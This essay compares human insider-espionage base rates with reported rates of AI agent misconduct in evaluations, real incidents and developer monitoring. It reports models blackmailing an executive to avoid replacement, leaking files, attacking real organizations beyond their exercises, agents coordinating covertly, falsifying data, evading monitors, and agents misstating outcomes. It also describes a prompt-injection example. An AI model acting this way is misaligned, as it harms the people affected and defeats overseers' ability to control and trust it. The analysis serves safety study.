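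In 2005, researchers drew up a short list of the most serious signs, such as keeping classified papers at home or meeting someone known to work for a foreign intelligence service. Focus groups understood why these should be reported but were less willing to report drinking, absences or marital trouble.

Their judgment is consistent with Bayes' rule. Few loyal employees meet foreign intelligence officers in secret, so such meetings have a high likelihood ratio. Troubled marriages are much weaker evidence because many loyal employees have them. However, the serious signs usually appear only after a person has begun to spy.

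Shaw and Sellers add that coworkers may fear ruining a career or provoking retaliation, or may think management favors the person. In the Hanssen and Montes cases, officials did little with the reports they received, so more reports would not have been enough.

Reports may also become rarer when people work from home. *Red Flags Reimagined* (2023), by a former CIA operations officer, describes observing behavior as a leading way to discover malicious insiders and argues that remote work makes this harder.

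### Using signs to offer help

Many practitioners would accept the arithmetic but say that warning signs are not meant to identify insiders on their own. INSA's *Assessing the Mind of the Malicious Insider* (2017) recommends using text analysis and other software, with privacy safeguards, to find employees at risk so that they can be offered counseling and assistance. Shaw calls the critical path a heuristic that was never meant as a definitive test. He and Sellers propose using it mainly to prioritize employees who have already come to an office's attention.

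This reply is strong when the help is worth having anyway. An employee who is deep in debt benefits from financial advice whether or not he would ever have sold a secret, so a false positive does little harm. Closing a departing employee's accounts also does little harm if the employee is no threat. Under the assumptions in the section on companies, a person who has just left is about ten times as likely to commit sabotage as a current employee. That ratio is too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is enough reason to close an account that nobody needs.

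The reply is weaker when offering help also means opening a security file on the employee. Employees who expect this will hide their problems, and coworkers will be slower to mention them. Shaw also warns managers not to assume that therapy has removed the risk, so an employee who accepts help may remain under suspicion.

Harsh treatment of suspected employees can create new insider threats. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and angry way security staff had treated him. If hostile inquiries turned 1 in 500 innocent people against their employer, investigating the 1,598 loyal employees who failed the committee's hypothetical polygraph would create about three new insiders, while the test caught eight spies.

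Looking for reassuring signs as well as warning signs can reduce false positives. *Accounting for Protective Factors in Screening, Vetting, and Insider Threat Decision-Making*, from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, says that vetting officials currently use favorable information only to offset unfavorable information. The paper proposes using favorable information to help decide which cases need attention first. A factor that is more common among loyal employees has a likelihood ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds that someone is an insider threat, just as a warning sign raises them. This approach would not have helped with Ana Montes, whose awards and certificates would have counted in her favor.

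## How often AI systems have misused their access

Researchers can give an AI model the same task hundreds of times and count the attempts, or runs, that end in misconduct. Runs differ because a model's output varies even when its instructions do not. Nobody can repeat a person's career to see how often they would have become a spy. The tests supply both a numerator and a denominator for a misconduct rate, which most of the evidence about people lacks. But testers usually choose conditions likely to provoke misconduct, so the resulting rate depends on the test as much as on the model.

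The published figures also use different units. Staged tests give a share of runs, an intrusion by many AI agents a share of agents, and a developer's monitoring of its own agents a share of tasks. Incidents that users report have no denominator. None of these units matches the person-year used in the estimate that about one in three million cleared Americans begins spying each year, because an agent may finish a run in minutes.

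### Models in a fictional company

Lynch and colleagues (2025), at the AI developer Anthropic, ran the best-known staged test, published as *Agentic Misalignment*. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a model could discover that the company planned to replace it with an agent that had different goals, or that the company was changing its strategy.

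In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. In another scenario, the model could leak confidential files to a competitor. Models from every developer in the study blackmailed someone or leaked files in at least some runs.

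Claude Opus 4's 96 percent blackmail rate comes from 100 runs, so it is accurate to within a few points for that scenario, but it is weak evidence of how models would behave in ordinary offices. The researchers had arranged the scenarios so that harming someone was almost the only way for the model to keep its position or its goal, whereas a real employee could complain, negotiate or look for another job. When the researchers told the model not to cause such harm, it still resorted to blackmail in 37 percent of runs.

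In another version, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it was being tested. The gap suggests that tests understate misconduct when a model recognizes them. But the researchers did not assign the belief at random, so whatever led the model to conclude that a run was real may also have made blackmail more likely. Both rates were far below the 96 percent seen without this instruction, so the instruction itself probably changed the model's behavior.

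Anthropic reports that its models since late 2025 have scored at or close to zero on these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), an outside paper on structuring a model's reasoning about ethical questions, repeated the blackmail and leaking scenarios with models from several developers. Every model clearly refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were heading toward a refusal when the length limit cut them off.

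Newer models may be better behaved, or they may have learned these particular scenarios, which developers and journalists have discussed widely since June 2025. The replication cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

### Newer staged tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger set of tests comparing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the share of runs with unwanted conduct. Where OpenAI tested several levels of reasoning effort (how long a model works through a problem before acting), the table uses the highest level.

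| Situation | Conduct counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a risky command | Trying the same thing again or bypassing the block | 5% | 0% |
| The workplace software has denied access | Looking for another way in | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise includes a poorly protected system that is off limits | Mounting a substantial attack on that system | 55.4% | 0% |
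| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following those instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions | Any unintended harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with rules on when to ask the user first | Any unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row, and it cannot have been trained on at least two of the tests, because OpenAI built them after its training ended. But OpenAI warns that a zero in these tests does not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. How much a zero means also depends on the number of runs. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, and no failures in 10,000 runs with a rate of up to about 0.03 percent.

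In the office tests without the rules, Sol made an unauthorized transaction in 38 percent of cases, about twice its overall rate of 18.8 percent. The overall rate includes unauthorized transactions, so OpenAI must have calculated the 38 percent over a smaller set of tasks, presumably those that involved transactions. Applying the 38 percent figure to all office work would overstate the danger.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a less reassuring result for Astra. It ran difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, with other AI models simulating the outside world. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent).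 This thirtyfold drop is larger than most of the differences between models in the table.

A later account gives a higher rate. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that AISI found completed attacks in 29.2 percent of Astra's runs and 6.3 percent of Sol's. Differences in the instructions or the model version could explain why the higher rate is more than twice the earlier one. It is harder to explain why Astra did worse than Sol here, when it did better in every OpenAI test in the table. Astra is a more capable hacker, so it may complete attacks that Sol would abandon or fail at. Neither model has a single rate of misconduct that holds across tests.

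Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage for three days. One test simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 percent), and Sol in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

Apollo itself gives these low rates little weight. In 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. Astra may have behaved better because of this, as an employee might on days when they expect auditors.

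### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in several hacking exercises attacked real organizations. The objection that nothing in a staged test is real does not apply to these cases, though the agents may not have known that their targets were real.

AISI's *Incident Report* provides the clearest denominator for a misuse rate. The institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm.

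| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The observed overall rate was 8 percent, but allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent. The overall rate also depends on which models the institute tested most. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had held, about 26 would have gone wrong.

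Actions are a poor unit for measuring how often misuse occurs, because most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same exercise. It also left accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so runs after that one were more likely to go wrong than runs before it.

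Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* repeats AISI's description of the attacks as unprompted. Nobody prompted the agents to attack these targets, but they had been told to hack something. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI notes that this does not fully explain the attacks, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

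Two weeks earlier, between 11 and 13 July, a much larger group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during another hacking evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

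The 700 agents were 58 percent of the 1,200, the highest rate in any of these real incidents. If each agent had decided independently, that sample would be enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points. But the agents were sharing what they found, so one agent's discovery could draw in hundreds of others. For estimating how often such intrusions begin, this was closer to one event than to 700, as with the CIA's Cuban agents who failed together. The denominator should be the number of comparable evaluations, regardless of how many agents each one had.

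OpenAI later looked for signs of the same behavior in its own hacking test. In a representative sample of Sol's runs, 43 percent included some speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. Astra considered contacting other agents in under 4 percent of runs and arguably tried to in 0.2 percent.

*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three models, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got into three real organizations during evaluations that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. Software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs had the same faulty setup. Dividing by all of Anthropic's evaluations would understate the rate, because most of them gave the models no way to reach outside systems.

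### How long discovery took

The table gives the dates for these incidents, together with an intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal that took place in June 2026.

| Incident | Began | Discovery | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | April 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to about 4 months before disclosure |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August | About 2 months |
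| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 9 days |
| AISI's exercise | 25 July 2026 | AISI's security staff noticed on 28 July | 3 days |

These lags are short compared with the years that Ames and Hanssen went undetected, but an agent can do more in nine days than a spy who has to carry documents out by hand. The lags are also minimums, because nobody has yet found the incidents from mid-2026 that will take a year to surface. Spies' careers looked short in the most recent group for the same reason.

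In at least two cases, the people running the agents did not discover the problem by monitoring them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own evaluation. AISI was not monitoring its exercise live, but its general security monitoring alerted staff to unusual traffic leaving the institute's systems. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, much as investigators in some of the human cases moved quickly once they had the right name.

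AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar conduct. This is the nearest equivalent to opening an adversary's archive, and it is far easier with AI agents than with people because developers and testers can record every action an agent takes.

### Developers' monitoring of ordinary work

Monitoring agents during ordinary work gives the closest estimate of a true base rate, because nobody has chosen the tasks to provoke misconduct. OpenAI's Astra card contains the most detailed figures. The company took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and replayed the last step of each with both Sol and Astra. Another model then rated the severity of the conduct from 0 to 4.

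| Severity | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Lesser problems, such as overstating success | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| 3 | Conduct a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or disabling monitoring | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | Conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan | None | None |

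Severe flags came up in about 13 of every 10,000 tasks for Sol and 6 of every 10,000 for Astra. For Astra, minor flags were more than 200 times as common as severe ones, so a total across all four severity levels would consist mostly of exaggerated progress reports.

Since no level 4 cases were observed, the upper bound on their rate is about 1 in 18,000 tasks. A hypothetical company running 100,000 such tasks a day could still have up to five or six level 4 cases a day, along with about 63 at level 3. A rate that sounds negligible for one employee can therefore matter for a system that does the work of thousands.

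Several features of the method affect how far to trust the figures:

- OpenAI replayed one step per task, with everything before it held fixed. If a task had ten steps with the same risk at each, the chance of a level 3 flag somewhere in it would be about 0.6 percent for Astra, ten times the published figure.
- The flags are a model's judgments. If it wrongly flagged one harmless task in 10,000, about five of Astra's 34 flags would be false alarms.
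- The agent worked with simulated tools. When a judge model had to pick the original from a pair of records, it chose Astra's replay 42.6 percent of the time, so the imitation was good but not perfect (a perfect one would win half the time).
- Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of tasks, against 2.8 percent for Sol. Leaving out the tasks where either model did so made little difference, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags.

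The monitor also relies on the agent's chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it acts. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in those notes and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. The number of flags could therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more misuse. Counts of caught spies similarly leave out those who were never detected, and nobody has measured how much misuse the monitor misses in Astra.

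OpenAI has also checked whether this kind of simulation predicts the problems that appear after a release, using roughly 1.3 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Conversations carry less risk than agents with tools, so the check is better evidence for the method than for any particular rate for agents.

Live monitoring of OpenAI's internal coding agents covered 99.9 percent of their traffic in early 2026. The rest came mainly from custom or local setups, which an insider of any kind might prefer. OpenAI said the monitor flagged everything that employees reported on their own, along with cases they had missed. If two detectors are independent, the cases one finds can be used to estimate the share the other misses. The monitor's match with employee reports is encouraging, but those reports cover only the kinds of conduct that employees notice.

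The rates may not apply to agents that work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. OpenAI paused access, rebuilt its safeguards and then restored limited use. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks but did not give the number of tasks, so a rate cannot be calculated.

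None of these figures covers the places where an insider would do the most damage. Pistillo and colleagues report that the US military's GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users, and that agents military staff create there may work with sensitive unclassified data. When OpenAI released Astra, it extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools (*Safety overview*, 2026). If it publishes the results, they will cover a much broader group of users than its own engineers.

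### Incidents that users report

Several groups collect users' online posts about bad experiences with AI agents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, searched posts on X for its report *Scheming in the Wild* (2026) and found nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system seemed to have deceived a user or worked against instructions. The monthly number rose about fivefold over that period.

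Like the Carnegie Mellon collection of company cases, this one has no denominator. The 700 cases would be 1 in 100,000 sessions if users held 70 million sessions with such systems in those months, but 1 in 10 million if they held 7 billion. The rise in cases is also hard to interpret, because a fivefold increase in the use of agents would produce it without any change in the models.

The posts are also a selected sample. A user has to notice the misconduct, recognize that it isn't a bug, and find it interesting enough to share. Dramatic cases spread, and a few may be invented or come from users who deliberately provoked the system. Mundane failures, such as a report that claims a test passed when nobody ran it, rarely reach a public collection, although they are the most common kind in OpenAI's monitoring.

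A single report can still show that something is possible. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the false statement was a lie or a second mistake.

### Mistakes, over-eagerness and intent

Most of the conduct behind these rates looks unlike that of a spy or a vengeful administrator. OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding work mainly to over-eagerness, combined with a habit of treating anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. Its examples of level 3 conduct by Astra fit this description. In one, the agent altered a safeguard that blocked an emergency change the user had requested. In another, an agent investigating duplicate notifications used a service's credentials without asking. In both cases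 the agent was trying to do what the user had requested, but by means the user had not approved.

The Hugging Face attack had a similar motive, as far as METR could tell. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers. AISI likewise concluded that its agents had been trying to complete their assigned exercise, and that deceiving people was a by-product.

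A plain mistake can turn into something worse. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark it was working on required participants to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, a mistake that a new employee might also have made. It then spent an hour finding a way past the barrier that kept it from publishing.

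Concealment is a better but imperfect sign of intent. The same model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner, but told the user what it was doing and why. In AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. AISI called that sequence the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

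The falsified labels in the Apollo case come closest to sabotage for the model's own purposes. No user had asked for false data, and when questioned afterward, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Astra did not falsify labels when the instructions explained that bad data would harm the models whose welfare was under study. That would fit with Astra having acted on some view of what was good for those models, but 17 cases are too few to be sure.

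Over-eager agents count as malicious insiders if they knowingly misuse their access, whatever their motive. In a subset of AISI's simulated runs chosen for being likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning every time, and often exceeded them anyway. It asked the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Much of this is knowing misuse. OpenAI's replay of Astra contains as many as 34 cases under this definition, but none if the agent must also have had a plan of its own.

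What an agent knew is also harder to establish than what a clerk knew, because the agent may think its surroundings aren't real. Astra often considered that possibility in AISI's simulations, and was sometimes right. In earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their limits. AISI does not yet know to what extent its own agents believed they were in a fictional exercise when they contacted real people.

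## Whether human rates transfer to AI systems

The known rate of espionage by cleared Americans is 0.36 per million person-years. The spies had passed a background investigation, risked prison if caught, and mostly acted for money or out of loyalty to another country. AI agents now have similar access, but whether this rate can help predict their conduct depends on how many of its causes apply to them.

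### The case for the comparison

Pistillo and colleagues call the AI risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one because both involve authorized access and actions that could damage national security, with or without intent. Neither element depends on how often models misbehave, so the argument would be the same whether one model in ten did or one in ten million. In their conclusion, they also call the models themselves functionally indistinguishable from human personnel, which evidence about access and ability cannot support. They suggest that AI may pose the greater risk, but their only reason is that insider programs do not yet cover it.

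Apollo Research does make a claim about likelihood in a later report, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). "Handoff" is their word for AI companies delegating research, then the review of that research, and finally decisions to their own agents. They see a "significant chance" that a company will eventually hand some of this work to a misaligned agent without knowing it. Their reasons are specific to AI, namely that developers have no reliable way to give a model the goals they intend and that models are getting better at recognizing tests. They do not put a number on the chance or draw on cases of human spies.

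Martin and Mercer carry over a way of describing insiders. Drawing on known human cases, Martin and Mercer list five ways in which insiders differ, and find a counterpart for each in AI:

- Intentionality is how far the insider knowingly does wrong. In a model it could come from its design, its instructions or behavior that nobody planned.
- External influence is how far someone outside directs or manipulates the insider.
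- Covertness is how well the insider hides. They expect AI to do better than people, partly because its training data may include every published insider case.
- Timing is whether the insider turned before or after joining. A model may be unsafe when an organization installs it, or become unsafe later through new data or altered instructions.
- Access is how much the insider can reach without having to engineer more.

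They warn against reading human traits into machines but defend the comparison as a source of hypotheses. The five features all describe existing insiders, so none of them helps estimate how many there will be. The evidence on the origins of insider risk is also, in their view, "flimsy" for people and AI alike. A later version, *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), adds that there is limited evidence that many personnel security practices work. An analyst who applies a human rate to AI systems therefore also takes on its weaknesses. In *Control & Computer Security*, a public conversation hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker was asked to compare how well governments handle insiders. He questioned what the measure would be and pointed out that the known cases are mostly the prosecuted ones.

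Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, makes a narrower comparison in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). She argues that a model that summarizes and ranks secret reports occupies an "insider-like position" even if it has no motive. Her example is Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence and so shaped what his service believed. A model that leaves out important reports could similarly distort an agency's judgment without stealing anything.

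*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the human analogy in the strongest terms, calling it "precise." It says the most dangerous human insiders have sincerely absorbed a slightly wrong version of their organization's goals and pass every audit until circumstances change. The case files offer little support for this, since Ames, Hanssen and Montes knowingly spied for foreign governments. The survey also concludes that no test before deployment can detect an AI agent like this, but that follows only because it defines such an agent as one that behaves correctly under testing. This leaves open how many agents fit the definition.

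### Objections to the comparison

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* that companies should plan for AI agents as they plan for employees. Several readers with IT backgrounds disagreed. One wrote that AI is a tool like a script or a macro, with no benefits or intent, and that a human administrator remains responsible for it. Another thought AI was easier to control than staff because it will never plug in a USB stick it found in a parking lot.

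If they are right, the proper comparison is with software failures, and the relevant record is how often automated systems delete the wrong data. This comparison fits much of the conduct that monitors have flagged. It fits less well for agents that edited their earlier activity after someone challenged them, because a macro does not respond to suspicion. Another reader replied that a script does only what its code specifies, whereas a model told "do not delete existing security checks" may still delete them.

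Shlegeris gives a practical reason for planning as if agents were insiders. Companies protect themselves from customers with fixed technical limits, because customers are numerous but need little access, and from engineers with code review and second signatures, because engineers are few but need wide access. He thinks agents pose both difficulties, since they will need the access of engineers and may be as numerous as customers. He is not certain they need so much access, and some readers thought narrow permissions would preserve most of the benefit of using agents.

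### Human insiders as a starting probability

No published estimate of AI misconduct appears to start from the rate at which people betray their employers. The nearest thing is an argument about stealth that Google DeepMind made for its Gemini 2.5 model in 2025, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examine in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. It appears in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In their reconstruction it runs as follows:

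1. People under ordinary workplace oversight cannot do unacceptable harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding it.
2. AI agents are similar to people in the relevant ways.
3. An AI agent under oversight designed for people would therefore need stealth at the level of the best humans to do such harm.
4. Gemini 2.5 lacks that level of stealth, so it cannot do such harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its users do not share.

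Barrett and colleagues call the second step an "unvalidated assumption." An AI agent may have far more chances to act than an employee, may use methods no person would think of, and may succeed by trying many things without understanding any of them. Barrett and colleagues describe the support for the first step as an intuitive analogy, and the spy cases are evidence against that step. Ames and Hanssen were careless and still did enormous harm, though they faced weaker oversight than an AI developer would promise.

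Barrett and colleagues build a safety case for an invented robotics company. It allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of unacceptable harm from scheming over three months, but they acknowledge that they did not derive the overall target from anything. They compare their case with guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, under which harmful behavior requires capability, opportunity and motivation. They say little about motivation because they assume that the agent is misaligned and examine whether controls would stop it. A company that plans this way needs no base rate for betrayal, but it still has to estimate how well its controls work.

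Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* takes the same approach, mostly comparing the two dangers on the assumption that they are present. It roughly estimates an 80 percent chance that spies will appear inside AI companies before AI makes human workers obsolete, and a 25 percent chance that models that conceal their real goals will appear by then. The first estimate is based on the expectation that foreign governments will try to steal the technology, and the second on theoretical arguments about training.

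The 80 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the American espionage rate. At 0.36 per million person-years, a company with 5,000 employees would have about a 0.9 percent chance of at least one new spy in five years. Multiplying the rate by six, to allow for undetected spies, raises the chance to about 5 percent. If Redwood's guess is roughly right, the rate for cleared government staff does not transfer even to people at AI companies.

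### Vetting

The American rate comes from people whom investigators had screened for debts, arrests and foreign contacts. Martin and Mercer find only loose analogies to most of these checks for AI systems. A developer's published description of a model resembles a CV, the model's training data resembles a person's past associations, and a public body could keep something like a criminal record for models.

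Testing is the closest thing to a background investigation for an AI system, but it has failed in at least one trial. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that standard alignment tests could not distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Testing still catches a good deal, as it did in the staged blackmail experiments, so models that reach customers have passed a kind of screening, though nobody knows how much it lowers the rate of insider threats.

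Because most known insiders became threats after they were hired, organizations recheck their staff, and Graves wants agencies to recheck models too. An agent can change much faster than an employee, because a developer can replace its underlying model overnight while the agent keeps its name, account and permissions. Barrett and colleagues would therefore suspend an agent's right to add code after any change to its model, supporting software or permissions, until the company had retested it. A person-year also assumes the same person is present all year, whereas an "agent-year" might cover four different models.

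### Motives and punishment

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the 209 spies in Herbig's database, and divided loyalties for 52. Graves notes that models do not betray anyone for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the four motives that intelligence officers traditionally look for. Debt has no obvious counterpart in a model, but divided loyalty has a rough one, since a misaligned model also pursues a goal that its employer did not choose. If only the divided-loyalty cases carried over to AI systems, and cleared spies had the same mix of motives as the rest, the rate would fall to about a quarter of its value, or 0.09 per million.

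Applying human insider threat rates to AI systems would leave out every cause that people do not have. Axios, in *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), reports that the company analyzed a million tasks done by coding agents. Most of the incidents it flagged came from agents that misunderstood instructions or pursued a goal too aggressively. Employees also do these things, but espionage rates do not count them.

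Anthropic has since explained the blackmail experiments, in an account Graves describes, by noting that its models learned from text full of stories about machines that resist being switched off, so a model in a similar scene may continue the plot. The blackmail therefore may not reflect a grievance, even though the model had learned that an executive planned to replace it. Anthropic also found that training models on the reasons for good behavior helped much more than showing them examples of it, which made little difference. If a developer can change the tendency that directly, a rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

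Fear of punishment presumably keeps the human rate down, though nobody knows by how much. Hanssen said that a serious risk of detection would have stopped him. One of Shlegeris's readers remarked that people behave partly because they have "skin in the game," since they can lose their jobs or be sued, while current agents cannot. Another answered that companies do remove models that perform badly. But a manager who dismisses one of 100 developers loses 1 percent of the team, whereas if the 100 are agents running on one model, a remedy for one affects all of them. That makes dismissal more disruptive, and managers may put it off.

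Martin and Mercer think deterrence could still work on outsiders who might try to plant or manipulate an AI insider. They say it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold the agent itself accountable, or who should answer for it.

### How much an agent does in a year

A cleared employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year. An AI agent can work around the clock, and a company can run many agents at once. OpenAI's research organization reported using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each day of human work, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

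Figures in the same report show that counting agents is very different from counting employees. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. Each transcript records one session. Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. If the two figures cover the same activity, each "agent" in that count was a slot filled by some 1,700 to 3,300 separate sessions a week, rather than a lasting individual like an employee.

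Whether more sessions mean more danger depends on where the misconduct comes from, and agent-years are a poor unit for both over-eager agents and models with hidden goals. A spy decides once to betray and then acts many times, and the espionage rate counts the decisions. An over-eager agent can go wrong on any task, so the natural unit is the task. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, the rate of severe flags for GPT-6 Astra was about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate an agent that did ten tasks a day would collect about two a year. A model with a hidden goal acquired it in training, before its first task, so the natural unit for that danger is the trained model.

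The number of actions a model takes also affects detection. Redwood Research points out that a scheming model could hide a few catastrophic actions among a very large number of ordinary ones, or spread the damage over many small failures that each look like an accident.

### Copies of the same model

An organization can usually assume that most of its employees are loyal. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that even 10 percent of a company's staff are spies, so the company can have some confidence in a randomly chosen employee to review suspicious work. But if an AI model is scheming in one setting, it may well be scheming in others, which would make a second copy of it a poor reviewer.

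Shared dispositions also help the defender. Catching one copy of a model can reveal a fault in all of them, whereas catching Ames did not lead the FBI to Hanssen. Researchers can then run follow-up experiments on the model that misbehaved.

### Recruiters and hostile text

Foreign intelligence services and acquaintances recruited about two in five of the Americans who began spying after 1990. Each recruitment took time, personal contact and usually money, and risked exposing the recruiter. An attacker can try to turn an AI agent by placing instructions in a web page, email or shared file that the agent will read. Martin and Mercer describe a message that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions and reveal senior managers' salaries. They add that training a model to follow instructions more closely tends to make it easier to manipulate.

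Text that works on one copy of a model will probably work on others, and the attacker can test it privately first if the model is publicly available. How often this kind of betrayal happens depends on how many people try to cause it and how well the organization filters what its agents read. Neither factor has much to do with the rate for cleared staff, who may meet a foreign intelligence officer once in a career or never.

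AI systems can also influence people. Barrett and colleagues compared their safety case with official guidance on human insiders and noticed they had left out the possibility that an agent might influence employees, make a malicious employee more capable, or give an outsider access. These cases involve both a human and an AI, so adding separate rates for each would count them twice or miss them.

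### Running the same test again

The strongest argument against applying human rates to AI systems is that researchers can study these systems directly. They can pause a model, copy it, erase its memory of a test and repeat the test with one detail changed. Redwood Research expects this to make sting operations easier to run on models than on people.

Running a test many times does not show how a model behaves when nobody is testing it. In Google DeepMind's simulations, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026), Gemini misbehaved in about 2 to 3 percent of runs, and the rate fell to near zero as the simulations became more realistic. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 behaved much worse in the runs where it wrote that the situation was real. Artificial tests may therefore overstate misconduct in one model and understate it in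 another, so there is no standard correction.

Researchers have begun to check what a model writes against its internal activity. Graves describes a method from Anthropic that translates part of that activity into ordinary language. It suggested that two Claude models believed they were being tested more often than they said so in writing. Although the translation is only partial, security officers have never had a comparable tool for employees.

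Very low rates are still impractical to measure. By the rule of three, researchers would need 7.5 million runs without misbehavior to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 0.4 runs per million, and the result would apply only to the situations they tested.

### A worked example with 30,000 agents

Suppose someone ignores these difficulties and applies the espionage rate, rounded to 0.4 per million, to Anthropic's 30,000 agents, counting each agent as one person.

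1. The expected number of betrayals in a year is 30,000 × 0.4 / 1,000,000 = 0.012.
2. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one betrayal is 1 − e^(−0.012), or about 1.2 percent.

At that rate, the company would expect to wait about 83 years for its first case if each agent counts as one employee. Measured by hours worked, however, 30,000 agents running day and night are equivalent to about 131,000 full-time employees, which raises the chance of a case to about 5 percent a year.

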